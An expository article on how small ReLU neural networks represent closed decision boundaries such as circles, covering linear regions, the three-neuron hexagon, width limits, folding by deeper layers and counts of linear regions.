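# How small neural classifiers represent nonlinear decision boundaries such as circles

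## The task: telling the inside of a circle from the outside

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. One of the simplest kinds takes the coordinates x and y of a point in the plane and returns a number called the score. A positive score puts the point in one class (inside the circle, say) and a negative score puts it in the other. The points where the score is zero make up the decision boundary. A boundary that is not a single straight line is nonlinear, and the circle is the standard example.

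A neural network builds its score out of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice of function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neurons that read the same inputs side by side form a hidden layer. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, and the number of hidden layers is the network's depth. After the last hidden layer comes one more weighted sum, this time without a ReLU, and the result is the score. For one hidden layer of width n the whole network is

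score(x, y) = c + v₁·ReLU(a₁x + b₁y + d₁) + … + vₙ·ReLU(aₙx + bₙy + dₙ)

which has 4n + 1 adjustable numbers. The ReLU is essential. As ESIEE's *Build a Neural Network*, a university lab exercise on this very problem, points out, without it the two layers of sums would collapse into a single sum, and extra neurons would add nothing.

Many networks return one score per class and pick the class with the highest score, the standard set-up that Aldroubi (2026) describes in *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*. With two classes, using the difference between the scores is essentially the same as using a single score.

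Training starts with random weights and biases and adjusts them to fit a set of example points whose class is known. A loss function measures how badly the current scores fit those examples. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight and bias would affect the loss, moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The most common loss, cross-entropy, turns the score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the point lies inside the circle. The penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability of its true class. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

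### Why a straight line fails

In the circle-versus-annulus task, one class fills a disc and the other fills a ring (an annulus) around it, with a gap between them. Chris Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) uses a disc of radius 1/3 and a ring with inner radius 2/3 and outer radius 1.

A linear classifier has the score ax + by + c, and its decision boundary is a straight line. Suppose the score is negative everywhere on the ring, as it should be. The centre of the disc is halfway between any point of the ring and the point directly opposite, and a linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends. So the score at the centre is also negative, which is wrong. Every other point of the disc is also the midpoint of some segment with both ends in the ring, so a linear classifier that classifies the whole ring correctly must misclassify the whole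 disc.

More training does not help. It moves and rotates the line but, as ESIEE puts it in a quiz answer, does not change the family of boundaries that the model can represent. The lab's data consist of two noisy rings with equal numbers of points, the inner one 0.4 times as wide as the outer. Ignoring the noise, the best line touches the inner ring without crossing it and cuts off about 37% of the outer one, so it classifies 68% of all points correctly. Because the rings look the same from every direction, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when both weights are zero and every point gets the same score. Gradient descent therefore moves toward that solution instead of the best line, and accuracy stays near 50%, the same as guessing.

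The lab uses this plateau to separate two kinds of failure. A model may be unable to represent the right boundary, as the line is, or training may fail to find a boundary the model can represent. The two can produce similar loss curves, but if a network has enough neurons to enclose the disc, the failure must be in training.

### The feature that makes it easy

The difficulty lies entirely in the choice of coordinates. Suppose that somebody computes x² + y², the squared distance from the centre, and hands that number to the classifier. Points of the disc have small values and points of the ring have large ones, so a single threshold separates them. With a circle of radius r the score is

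score = r² − x² − y²

which is positive inside the circle, zero on it and negative outside. It is also linear in the new feature. One can picture this by lifting each point of the plane to the height x² + y². The plane becomes a bowl, with the disc at the bottom and the ring further up the sides, and a flat horizontal cut divides the two.

Turcotte (2025), in *Circular Separability*, a notebook for a university course, did this with 1,200 noisy points from two rings, the inner one 0.35 times the radius of the outer. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, placed its threshold at a squared distance of 0.545, which corresponds to a circle of radius 0.74. The threshold is close to halfway between the two squared radii, 0.12 and 1, so the circle lies slightly outside the midpoint of the gap between the rings. Turcotte then gave the classifier all the products of the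 coordinates up to degree two, without selecting the relevant ones, and got the same boundary.

A model needs very few parameters when the shape is built in. Aldroubi fitted a circular shell to a similar data set with just four parameters, which set the two coordinates of its centre and its inner and outer radii. It classified 98.9% of test points correctly, against 98.6% for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 1,218 parameters. The gap is smaller than the spread of 0.58 points that Aldroubi reports for the small model, so it seems fair to treat the two as equally accurate, though the shell has about a three-hundredth as many parameters.

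Choosing the squared distance as an input requires knowing the shape of the boundary beforehand. Turcotte also tried it on a problem in which the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. It was useless there because both classes occur at every distance from the centre, though the product xy would have worked. A network with two hidden layers of four neurons, which received only the raw coordinates, handled both problems with the same code. It reached 100% accuracy on held-out points for the rings and 99.5% for the signs. Its neurons used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. Turcotte found that training also converged quickly with ReLUs, but the boundary consisted of straight segments.

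A network learns its own features. Dartmouth's *Neural network pictures*, a course page, describes the hidden layer as a learned map that rearranges the points until a linear readout can separate the classes. This map need not resemble x² + y², and a ReLU network cannot compute a square exactly because its score is made of flat pieces. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on the circle-versus-annulus task and remark that such networks do not intrinsically exploit its rotational symmetry. Without x² + y² as a feature, the networks approximate the circle with a polygon.

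### The neighbouring test problems

The circle is one of a small family of two-dimensional problems that researchers and teachers use often, each of which requires a different kind of boundary. scikit-learn's *Generated datasets*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, describes functions that generate concentric circles and "moons", and recommends both for visualisation. Its circles are two thin, noisy rings with an empty centre. Using a ring instead of a filled disc makes little difference here, because a closed curve through the gap between the classes separates them in either case.

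XOR, or exclusive or, is the oldest of these problems. It has four points at the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a class. Fahlman, in *XOR*, a note from a benchmark collection at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it perhaps the simplest learning problem that no line can solve, and credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with pointing out its importance. A line fails because any linear score has the same sum over both pairs of opposite corners, while separating the classes would require one sum to be positive and the other negative. XOR tests whether a network can combine two inputs when neither determines the class alone, but not whether it can enclose a region, since a strip between two parallel lines can hold one pair of corners and leave out the other. The classic network for XOR has two hidden neurons and nine weights and biases in total.

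The two moons are interlocking half-circles. Neither surrounds the other, and the boundary between them is an open, wavy curve. A straight line classifies most of the points correctly, so the problem mainly tests whether a network learns to curve its boundary to classify the rest.

Two spirals that wind around each other are much harder to separate, because the boundary has to be long as well as curved. Fahlman, in *Two Spirals*, traces the problem to Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation, who posted it to a mailing list. It has 194 points on two spirals that each circle the origin three times. In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock needed about 20,000 passes through the data, on average, to train a network with 138 weights on it. Training time depended heavily on network size. In another set of runs that Fahlman lists, a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons learned the task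 in 13,900 passes, while one with layers of 16 and 8 took 300,000. More recently, Aldroubi's 1,218-parameter network reached 99.5% accuracy on a pair of spirals after 200 passes. Those spirals made only two turns and had five times as many points, so better training methods can't account for the whole difference.

Of these problems, only the circle requires a network to form a closed boundary, and a circle is the simplest closed curve. This makes it useful for studying how a network joins the pieces of a boundary.

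### Why study a problem that is already solved

Classifying points as inside or outside a circle doesn't require a neural network, but the task is useful for interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. The right answer is known in advance, so any departure from a circle in the learned boundary comes from the network or its training.

With two inputs, one can also colour each point of the plane by its score and see the complete function on a single page, including its behaviour where there were no training examples. Donald Hobson chose a circle classifier with 20 hidden neurons for this reason in *Exploring toy neural nets under node removal section 1*, a study of what happens when neurons are removed. Each neuron can be plotted the same way, because its output is also a function of x and y. Fahlman had already given this as the reason two-dimensional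 benchmarks are interesting. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) presents TensorFlow Playground, a web page where anyone can train a small network and watch a heatmap for every neuron change as it learns. Users can add the squared coordinates as inputs and see a network with no hidden layer separate the inside of the circle from the outside. The heatmaps also show that in some oversized networks, single neurons in the middle had already learned the whole classification and many others had little effect on the result.

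Finally, these networks have few enough weights to read them all. A network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of three neurons has 13 adjustable numbers, and one can work out by hand what each contributes. Training is also quick enough to repeat many times and check whether it produces the same mechanism each time. *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 100 training runs on XOR. In all the networks that reached full accuracy, the neurons acted as the same set of logical gates. In those that stalled at 75%, all three neurons computed a single gate, "neither input is on".

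Recent work still uses problems of about this size. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network with a deliberately small hidden layer to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs, to see what kind of circuit it would learn. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) begin by asking whether a network can tell apart two interlocking rings in three-dimensional space, a problem closely related to separating a disc from the ring around it.

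It is much less certain how far this carries over to large networks. scikit-learn's *Classifier comparison*, a gallery of two-dimensional boundary plots, advises taking the plots "with a grain of salt" because high-dimensional data are often easier to separate linearly. A flat boundary can separate more points when there are more dimensions. In the plane, a line can divide three points into two groups in every possible way, provided they are not all on one line, but XOR shows that it cannot do so for four. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions a flat boundary can divide 785 points in general position in every possible way. The enclosure that makes the circle hard may also be rare in practice. Olah doubted, in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, that images of cats completely surround images of dogs.

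Olah was more sceptical still in a May 2025 online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an article based on that essay. He wrote that he had spent a decade trying to understand networks through topology, the study of properties such as enclosure that survive stretching, and had made little progress. He had had more success with the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, and with tracing the connections between them. His judgement does not affect the geometry of small networks, which one can check directly, but it does mean that a mechanism found in a circle classifier is at best a hypothesis about a large model.

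In the plane, two questions are worth studying. The first is how a network builds a closed curve from straight pieces. The second is how the boundary changes when training continues, a neuron drops out or someone edits the weights. The whole curve might grow or shift, or it might stay in place while the predicted class flips in small patches.

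## How one hidden layer closes a boundary

With **x** standing for the point (x, y), the one-hidden-layer score from the previous section is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs:

score(**x**) = c + v₁ ReLU(w₁·**x** + d₁) + … + vₙ ReLU(wₙ·**x** + dₙ)

where wᵢ is the pair of input weights (aᵢ, bᵢ) and wᵢ·**x** is its dot product with the point, aᵢx + bᵢy. The number vᵢ is the neuron's output weight, which sets how much the neuron adds to the score or takes away from it.

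A neuron switches between off and on along its kink line, wᵢ·**x** + dᵢ = 0. Its output is zero on one side and rises in proportion to the distance from the line on the other, so a plot of the output looks like a sheet of paper with a single fold. The kink lines cut the plane into pieces called linear regions. The same neurons are on everywhere inside a region, and the list of which are on and off is the region's activation pattern. The off neurons add nothing and each on neuron adds a linear function, so the score within a region is linear plus a constant. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same structure for networks of any depth, which reduce to a single linear transformation within each region.

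The score is linear within each region, and a linear function is zero along a straight line, so each region contains at most one straight piece of the boundary (except in the rare case where the score is zero across a whole region). The pieces join up because the score is continuous, and they can change direction only at kink lines, where the linear function changes. In *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on the circle-versus-annulus task, Sattelberg (2026) uses these facts to work out which closed shapes the smallest networks can produce.

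Within a region, the gradient of the score (the direction in which it rises fastest) is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are on, and the boundary is perpendicular to it. Crossing the kink line of neuron i adds vᵢwᵢ to the sum or removes it, so the boundary turns there, and the sign of vᵢ determines which way it bends. If every output weight is negative, the score is a concave function and the set of points with a positive score is convex. Mixed signs allow dents in that set. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) prove a version of this in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* for layers with as many neurons as inputs, where the signs of the output weights determine how the outer pieces of the boundary curve relative to the central one.

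### The three-neuron example

In the plane, the smallest hidden layer that can close a boundary has three neurons. A convenient example is

score(**x**) = 1 − ReLU(u₁·**x**) − ReLU(u₂·**x**) − ReLU(u₃·**x**)

with u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). These are three arrows of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and they add up to zero. The biases are all zero and the output weights are all −1.

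With no biases, all three kink lines pass through the centre and divide the plane into six wedges of 60° each. A neuron is on when the point's direction is within 90° of the neuron's arrow, so the wedges alternate between one neuron on and two. No wedge has all three on or all three off.

Where only neuron 1 is on, the score is 1 − u₁·**x**, which is zero on a line at distance 1 from the centre. Where neurons 1 and 2 are both on, the score is 1 − (u₁ + u₂)·**x**. The three arrows sum to zero, so u₁ + u₂ equals −u₃, which is also an arrow of length 1, at 60°. The boundary in this wedge is therefore also on a line at distance 1 from the centre. The same reasoning applies to the other four wedges.

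| Wedge | Neurons on | Score | Edge of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° to 30° | 1 | 1 − x | x = 1 |
| 30° to 90° | 1 and 2 | 1 − (x + √3y)/2 | x + √3y = 2 |
| 90° to 150° | 2 | 1 + (x − √3y)/2 | −x + √3y = 2 |
| 150° to 210° | 2 and 3 | 1 + x | x = −1 |
| 210° to 270° | 3 | 1 + (x + √3y)/2 | x + √3y = −2 |
| 270° to 330° | 1 and 3 | 1 − (x − √3y)/2 | x − √3y = 2 |

The six edges form a regular hexagon. Each edge touches the circle of radius 1 at its midpoint, so the hexagon's inner radius is 1. The corners lie on the kink lines. On the vertical kink line, x = 0, the second and third edges in the table meet at y = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, and by symmetry every corner is that far from the centre. A plot of the score is a six-sided pyramid with its peak at height 1 above the centre, and the boundary is the pyramid's outline at height 0.

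In this example, the neurons' kink lines run through the middle of the hexagon and produce its corners, while the slopes between those lines produce its sides. The idea that each neuron draws one side, so that three neurons make a triangle, is still partly true. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, trained a layer of three neurons on a disc and a ring in TensorFlow Playground and describes the resulting loop as a triangle, made by three lines, that the activation function rounds off.

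With ReLUs, giving each neuron in the example a bias of −d produces shapes between the triangle and the hexagon. The kink lines move outward by a distance d and form a triangle, inside which all three neurons are off and the score is constant at 1. The boundary surrounds this triangle with three long edges parallel to its sides, at distance 1 + d from the centre, and three short edges that cut off the corners, at distance 1 + 2d. The long edges are 1 + 3d times the length of the short ones. For large d the shape is close to a triangle with blunt corners, and as d shrinks to zero it becomes the regular hexagon. Sattelberg describes the hexagon as the "expansion" of a triangle.

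### The other shape: a quadrilateral

According to Sattelberg, a layer of three neurons can close the boundary in one other form, a convex quadrilateral. Here is a network that does it:

score(x, y) = 3 − 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(y) − ReLU(2 − x − y)

The network's boundary is the square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The kink lines of the first two neurons are the coordinate axes, and all four corners lie on them. The third neuron switches off along the line x + y = 2, which lies entirely outside the square, so in a plot of the kink lines this neuron appears to have no effect on the boundary.

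The third neuron is needed to close the square. In the lower left quarter of the plane, where x and y are both negative, the first two neurons are off. Without the third neuron, the score would be constant there, so no boundary could cross that quarter and the square would be missing a side. The third neuron is on throughout the square and makes the score 1 + x + y in the lower left quarter. This score is zero along the missing side. In the other three quarters, the first two neurons change the score's slope to form the remaining sides. Sattelberg also explains that the third neuron is needed because the region where the other two are off needs a linear function that is not constant.

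The square is a worse approximation to a circle. Its corners are √2 ≈ 1.414 times as far from the centre as the midpoints of its sides, and this is the best that any quadrilateral can do. If the disc has radius r₁ and the ring begins at radius r₂, the boundary has to fit in between, so the two shapes need gaps of different sizes:

- the hexagon requires r₂ ≥ 1.155 r₁
- the square requires r₂ ≥ 1.414 r₁

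The data sets in the previous section leave more room than this, with r₂ between 2 and about 2.9 times r₁, ignoring noise. To fit the three-neuron example to Olah's disc of radius 1/3, only the constant has to change. Replacing 1 with c puts the hexagon between radii c and 1.155c, so any c between 0.333 and 0.577 separates the disc from the ring. Sattelberg's experiments used a ratio of exactly √2, at which a quadrilateral fits only if it is a square, while the hexagon still has some room. These figures show which boundaries exist but not how often training finds them.

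### Why width two fails at any depth

Vallin and colleagues prove that, outside some exceptional settings of the weights, a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of d neurons can produce only d different boundaries, if shapes that differ by a shift, a rotation or a uniform stretch or shear count as the same. In the plane, the two possible boundaries are an open chain of three straight pieces and a single bend. The score 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) gives the chain. Its boundary runs up along x = 1 to (1, 0), then along x + y = 1 to (0, 1), then left along y = 1. The region inside extends infinitely to the lower left.

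Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* contains a short argument that adding more layers of two neurons can't close the gap, at least for smooth activation functions such as tanh. A layer with two inputs and two tanh neurons multiplies the input point by a 2 × 2 weight matrix, shifts it and applies tanh to each coordinate. If the matrix is invertible, each step is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the layer can stretch and bend the plane but can't tear or fold it. The image of the ring therefore still surrounds the image of the disc after any number of such layers, and the final readout is a straight line, which can't separate a set from another that surrounds it. If the matrix is not invertible, it flattens the plane onto a line, and some points of the disc land on top of points of the ring.

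The essay notes that the proof does not cover the ReLU, which has no inverse because it sends all negative numbers to zero. This gap matters because flattening half of the plane might undo an enclosure. Two proofs from 2018 cover the ReLU in different ways.

Johnson replaces the flat half of the ReLU with a curve that rises very slightly. The new function has an inverse, so an argument like Olah's applies, and every boundary the network produces is unbounded. Johnson then shows that a sequence of functions with unbounded boundaries can't converge to a function with a bounded one, so the result also holds for the ReLU. It holds for any number of inputs n ≥ 2, any number of layers and any threshold on the score, as long as no hidden layer has more than n neurons.

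Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, follow the points where a ReLU is off. Their argument is worth going through because it also reveals what the third neuron changes. Let C be one connected piece of the region with positive score, in a network with two inputs and two neurons in every hidden layer. Assume that the weight matrix of every hidden layer is invertible. (If one is not, an arbitrarily small change makes it so, and the proof includes a step to show that this does no harm.)

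Suppose first that every neuron is on at every point of C. Then the score is a single linear function throughout C, so C is a half-plane, which is unbounded.

Otherwise, some neuron is off somewhere in C. Take the earliest layer in which this happens, and a point of C where one of that layer's neurons is off. The layer has two neurons and two inputs, so there is a direction in which the sum going into the off neuron falls while the sum going into the other neuron stays the same. Moving in this direction keeps the off neuron off and the other neuron's output constant, so the score doesn't change. The earlier layers, if there are any, are fully on throughout C and act there as an invertible linear map plus a shift, so the movement corresponds to a straight path in the input plane. That path could leave C only through a point where the score is zero, but the score stays constant and positive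 along it. The path therefore stays in C however far it goes, and C is unbounded.

The argument fails for a layer with three neurons. Fixing the sums of two neurons already determines a point in the plane, so no direction remains in which to lower the third neuron's sum.

Experiments agree with the theorem. Beise and colleagues trained networks with one, two or ten hidden layers to separate two concentric circles, and their equivalents in up to 20 dimensions. None of the 1,200 training runs with hidden layers only as wide as the number of inputs reached 100% accuracy on the test points. In TensorFlow Playground, Johnson trained a network with six hidden layers, the most the page allows, and two neurons in each. The region it classified as inside wrapped around the disc but kept a neck that extended past the edge of the picture. Johnson says extra layers can narrow the neck but can't close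 it.

Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, found that the boundary of a width-two ReLU network had roughly the same shape at every depth they tried. They then trained networks with one neuron per hidden layer and skip connections, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. These networks closed the boundary when they had two or more hidden layers. This is consistent with the theorem because the skip connection carries both coordinates past the neuron. Lin and Jegelka grant that one could count the skip connection as two more units, which makes three per layer.

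Width-two networks can be accurate even though they cannot close the boundary. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, prove that on a bounded square, ReLU networks of width two with enough layers can approximate any reasonable target function as closely as one likes, when the error is averaged over the area. For the disc and the ring, this means that the neck can be arbitrarily thin and the share of misclassified points arbitrarily small. That share never reaches zero for a full ring, because the neck has to cross the ring somewhere. In practice, training may stop well short of this accuracy. Olah's width-two network, which had a single hidden layer, settled at 80%.

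The limit also does not apply when neither class encloses the other. Beise and colleagues fitted every MNIST digit training image using hidden layers much narrower than the 784 inputs.

### One closed piece at most

In a network with one hidden layer, three neurons can close a boundary around one region of the plane, but it takes at least four to mark two separate discs as inside and everything around them as outside. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements*, prove that with n inputs and a single hidden layer of n + 1 neurons (three neurons for two inputs), each decision region has at most one bounded connected component. The theorem excludes exceptional thresholds, such as one for which the boundary passes exactly through a peak of the score.

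In the plane, three kink lines cannot produce an inside region with two separate bounded components. Suppose they did. Because the score is linear in every region between the lines, it would reach its maximum in each component at a point where kink lines cross. Three lines have at most three crossings, and any two of these lie on a common line with no other crossing between them. The score is therefore a single linear function on the segment that joins the two peaks. But to leave one component and enter the other, it would have to fall below zero and rise again along that segment, which a linear function cannot do.

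The three-neuron example is even more restricted, since all three kink lines meet at the centre and the score can have only one peak. The theorem does not cover layers with four or more neurons, because some pairs of crossings then share no kink line and the argument does not apply.

### Rounder polygons from more neurons

The three-neuron example extends to any odd number of neurons. Take n arrows of length 1, spread evenly around the circle, and let

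score(**x**) = 1 − k [ReLU(u₁·**x**) + … + ReLU(uₙ·**x**)]

with k = 2 sin(π/2n), which keeps the inner radius at 1. For three neurons k is 1, for five it is 0.618 and for nine 0.347, so each neuron matters less as the layer grows.

ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2. The arrows sum to zero, so the linear halves cancel when the neurons are added, leaving half the sum of the absolute values |uᵢ·**x**|. This sum is the same at **x** and −**x**, so each kink line produces two corners of the boundary, on opposite sides of the centre. With n evenly spaced lines, the boundary is a regular polygon with 2n sides, each spanning an angle of π/n as seen from the centre. The corners are 1/cos(π/2n) times as far from the centre as the midpoints of the sides.

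| Neurons | Sides | Outer radius ÷ inner radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.155 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.414 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.051 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.155 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.026 |
| 9 | 18 | 1.015 |

An even number of evenly spaced arrows wastes half of the kink lines, because the arrows form opposite pairs and each pair shares one line. Four such neurons compute |x| + |y|, whose boundary is a square, so they approximate a circle less well than three do. Six do exactly as well as three. An even number of neurons can avoid this waste if their arrows are not evenly spaced.

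For odd n, no convex boundary from a single hidden layer can fit a circle more closely than the regular polygon with 2n sides. A convex curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so n kink lines allow at most 2n corners and 2n sides. At least one side must therefore span an angle of π/n or more seen from the centre, which puts its nearest point at most cos(π/2n) times the outer radius away. The regular polygon reaches this limit.

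The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of neurons, n. For a small angle t, 1/cos t is about 1 + t²/2, so with t = π/2n the outer radius exceeds the inner one by about π²/8n², or 1.23/n². This gives 4.9% for five neurons and 1.5% for nine, close to the exact values of 5.1% and 1.5%. The approximation is less accurate for three neurons, giving 13.7% instead of 15.5%. Thirteen neurons bring the difference below 1%, and reducing it by a factor of a hundred takes about ten times as many neurons. If the target circle runs halfway between the inner and outer radii, the boundary differs from it by at most half of these amounts.

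As n grows, the pyramid turns into a cone, and the score approaches 1 minus the distance from the centre. For r = 1, this limit is zero on the same circle as the previous section's r² − x² − y², but it falls at a constant rate with distance, whereas r² − x² − y² falls more and more steeply.

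## What further layers and other activation functions add

A neuron in a second hidden layer works like one in the first, except that its inputs are the first layer's outputs h₁, h₂, …, hₙ instead of the coordinates x and y. It switches between off and on where its weighted sum is zero:

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + b = 0

This equation describes a flat shape in the space with the h's as coordinates, which is a straight line if the first layer has two neurons and a plane if it has three.

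In the input plane, the same set of points usually bends. The left side of the equation is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs plus a constant, like the score of a network with one hidden layer, so the kink line follows the same rule as that network's decision boundary. It is straight inside each linear region of the first layer and turns only where it crosses the kink line of a first-layer neuron i, because the gradient of the sum changes by aᵢwᵢ there.

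In the three-neuron example, the neurons' outputs are hᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·**x**). If we add a second layer consisting of the single neuron ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃), the kink line of this neuron is the hexagon.

A bent kink line can run to infinity at both ends, close into a ring, or consist of several separate pieces. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a ring in which three first-layer lines form a triangle and the kink line of a second-layer neuron runs around it in six segments. In the three-neuron example with biases of −d, the decision boundary runs around the triangle in the same way.

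With rings, a network can change the score in one region only. ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃) is a pyramid inside the hexagon and zero outside it. A single hidden layer cannot produce a function that is nonzero only on a bounded patch, because each of its kink lines runs to infinity and changes the gradient by the same amount along its whole length.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce a ReLU network of any depth, for any number of inputs. For two inputs, this already followed from an older bound. Layers beyond the second can still reduce the number of neurons needed.

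### A network with three layers of eight

Sattelberg and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons on the circle-versus-annulus task and plotted its kink lines one layer at a time.

- **First layer.** The kink lines are straight. Some neurons have none in the plotted area.
- **Second layer.** The kink lines bend, but only where they cross a line from the first layer.
- **Third layer.** The kink lines can turn at those of either earlier layer.
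- **Output.** The points where the score is zero form a closed polygon between the disc and the ring.

The final boundary closely follows the kink line of one second-layer neuron, and Sattelberg and colleagues infer that the network did not need its third layer. The three-neuron example shows how a boundary can follow a kink line. The score 0.1 − ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1) is 0.1 inside the hexagon, starts to fall at its edge, and reaches zero on a hexagon 10% larger. Changing the neuron's output weight from −1 to −10 makes the second hexagon only 1% larger than the first.

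Many of the other kink lines do not affect the boundary. Sattelberg and colleagues also found 90 different linear functions in the network's regions, most of them nearly identical to one of a few functions.

Sattelberg and colleagues (2023) also animated the training process. In the animations, the early layers set up most of the structure and the deeper ones modify it slightly. On a harder problem that combined the circle with XOR, the second layer set up most of the structure and the later layers refined it. These results don't show that late layers matter little in general. They come from looking at plots of a few networks, on tasks that leave the last layers little to do, since one hidden layer is enough to separate a disc from a ring.

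### Folding the plane until a flat cut works

One can follow the data points as the layers move them, as Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* does, instead of drawing every neuron's kink line in the input plane.

The essay starts with a one-dimensional version of the task. One class fills the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and the other lies beyond ±2/3 on both sides, so no single threshold separates them. Two neurons that switch at −1/2 and 1/2 turn the line into a curve in the plane, and a straight line can separate the middle of this curve from its ends. For the disc and the ring, a third neuron adds a third dimension, in which the disc can move out of the ring's plane.

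In the three-neuron example, the first layer sends the point (x, y) to (h₁, h₂, h₃). In a wedge with two neurons on, the remaining coordinate is zero, so the wedge lands on one of the three flat walls that meet at the corner of a box. In a wedge with one neuron on, only one coordinate is nonzero, so the whole wedge collapses onto an edge between two walls. The centre of the disc goes to the corner.

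The boundary is the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1, which cuts off this corner along a triangle. Three sides of the hexagon become the triangle's sides, and the other three, from the wedges where only one neuron is on, shrink to its vertices. The layer has turned the input plane into an angular version of the bowl x² + y².

Three tanh neurons would turn the plane into a smooth curved sheet without merging any points, provided their input weights do not all lie along one line. The ReLU layer does merge points, and this seems to help. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) reports that, in networks with near-perfect accuracy, the numbers of separate pieces and holes in the data fell much faster from layer to layer with ReLUs than with tanh. Deep networks spread this simplification fairly evenly over their layers, unlike the network with three layers of eight neurons. The data sets in that study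 were topologically more complicated, which may explain the difference.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes such merging as folding. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so four ReLUs can replace (x, y) with (|x|, |y|). This folds the plane along both axes and stacks the four quadrants on top of each other. Any boundary that later layers draw on the folded plane then appears in all four quadrants.

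Repeated folding produces nearly circular polygons with few neurons. After the first four neurons, a layer of three can fold the quarter-plane along its diagonal. Two of the three measure the distance from the diagonal, one for each side, and the third measures the position along it. Each further layer of three neurons folds the remaining wedge in half again. A straight cut across the final wedge, perpendicular to its middle line, unfolds into a regular polygon, like a single cut through folded paper.

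| Hidden layers | Neurons | Sides from folding | Most sides of a convex polygon from one layer of as many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 32 | 26 |
| 5 | 16 | 64 | 32 |

With up to ten neurons, a single layer does better than folding. Beyond that, folding is better by a growing margin, because every three extra neurons double the number of sides and divide the error by about four, while a single layer needs twice as many neurons for the same improvement. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a similar result for multiplying two numbers, where the size of the ReLU network need only grow with the logarithm of the accuracy.

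Training may not find such folds. Montúfar and colleagues compared one layer of 20 neurons with two layers of ten on a two-dimensional problem, and the deeper network followed the target boundary more accurately, with more straight pieces. But their theoretical results rely on carefully chosen weights. Small changes to those weights do not reduce the number of regions, so random weights have some chance of producing as many, though they note that the chance may be very small.

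### How many regions there are

Three neurons have 2³ = 8 conceivable activation patterns, but three lines divide the plane into at most 7 regions. Two crossing lines make four regions. A third line that crosses them at two different points is cut into three pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, which brings the total to seven. In the three-neuron example with biases of −d, the missing pattern is "all three on", because u₁·**x**, u₂·**x** and u₃·**x** add up to zero and so can't all be greater than d. Without the biases there are only six regions, because all three lines meet at one point.

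In general, the nth line adds at most n regions, so a single layer of n neurons divides the plane into at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. With d inputs, the bound is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). As Montúfar and colleagues explain, a layer reaches it exactly when its kink lines (or, with more inputs, flat kink surfaces) are in general position. In the plane this means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point.

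Each further layer cuts up the regions that the earlier ones left, as *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes. Folding makes this efficient, because one new kink line on the folded plane cuts many regions of the original. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example with one input, where four neurons can make a zigzag with four straight pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Applying the same zigzag to the result in the next layer gives 16 pieces, and L layers give 4ᴸ. A single layer with the same 4L neurons gives at most 4L + 1, so three layers of four neurons give 64 pieces, compared with at most 13 from one layer of 12.

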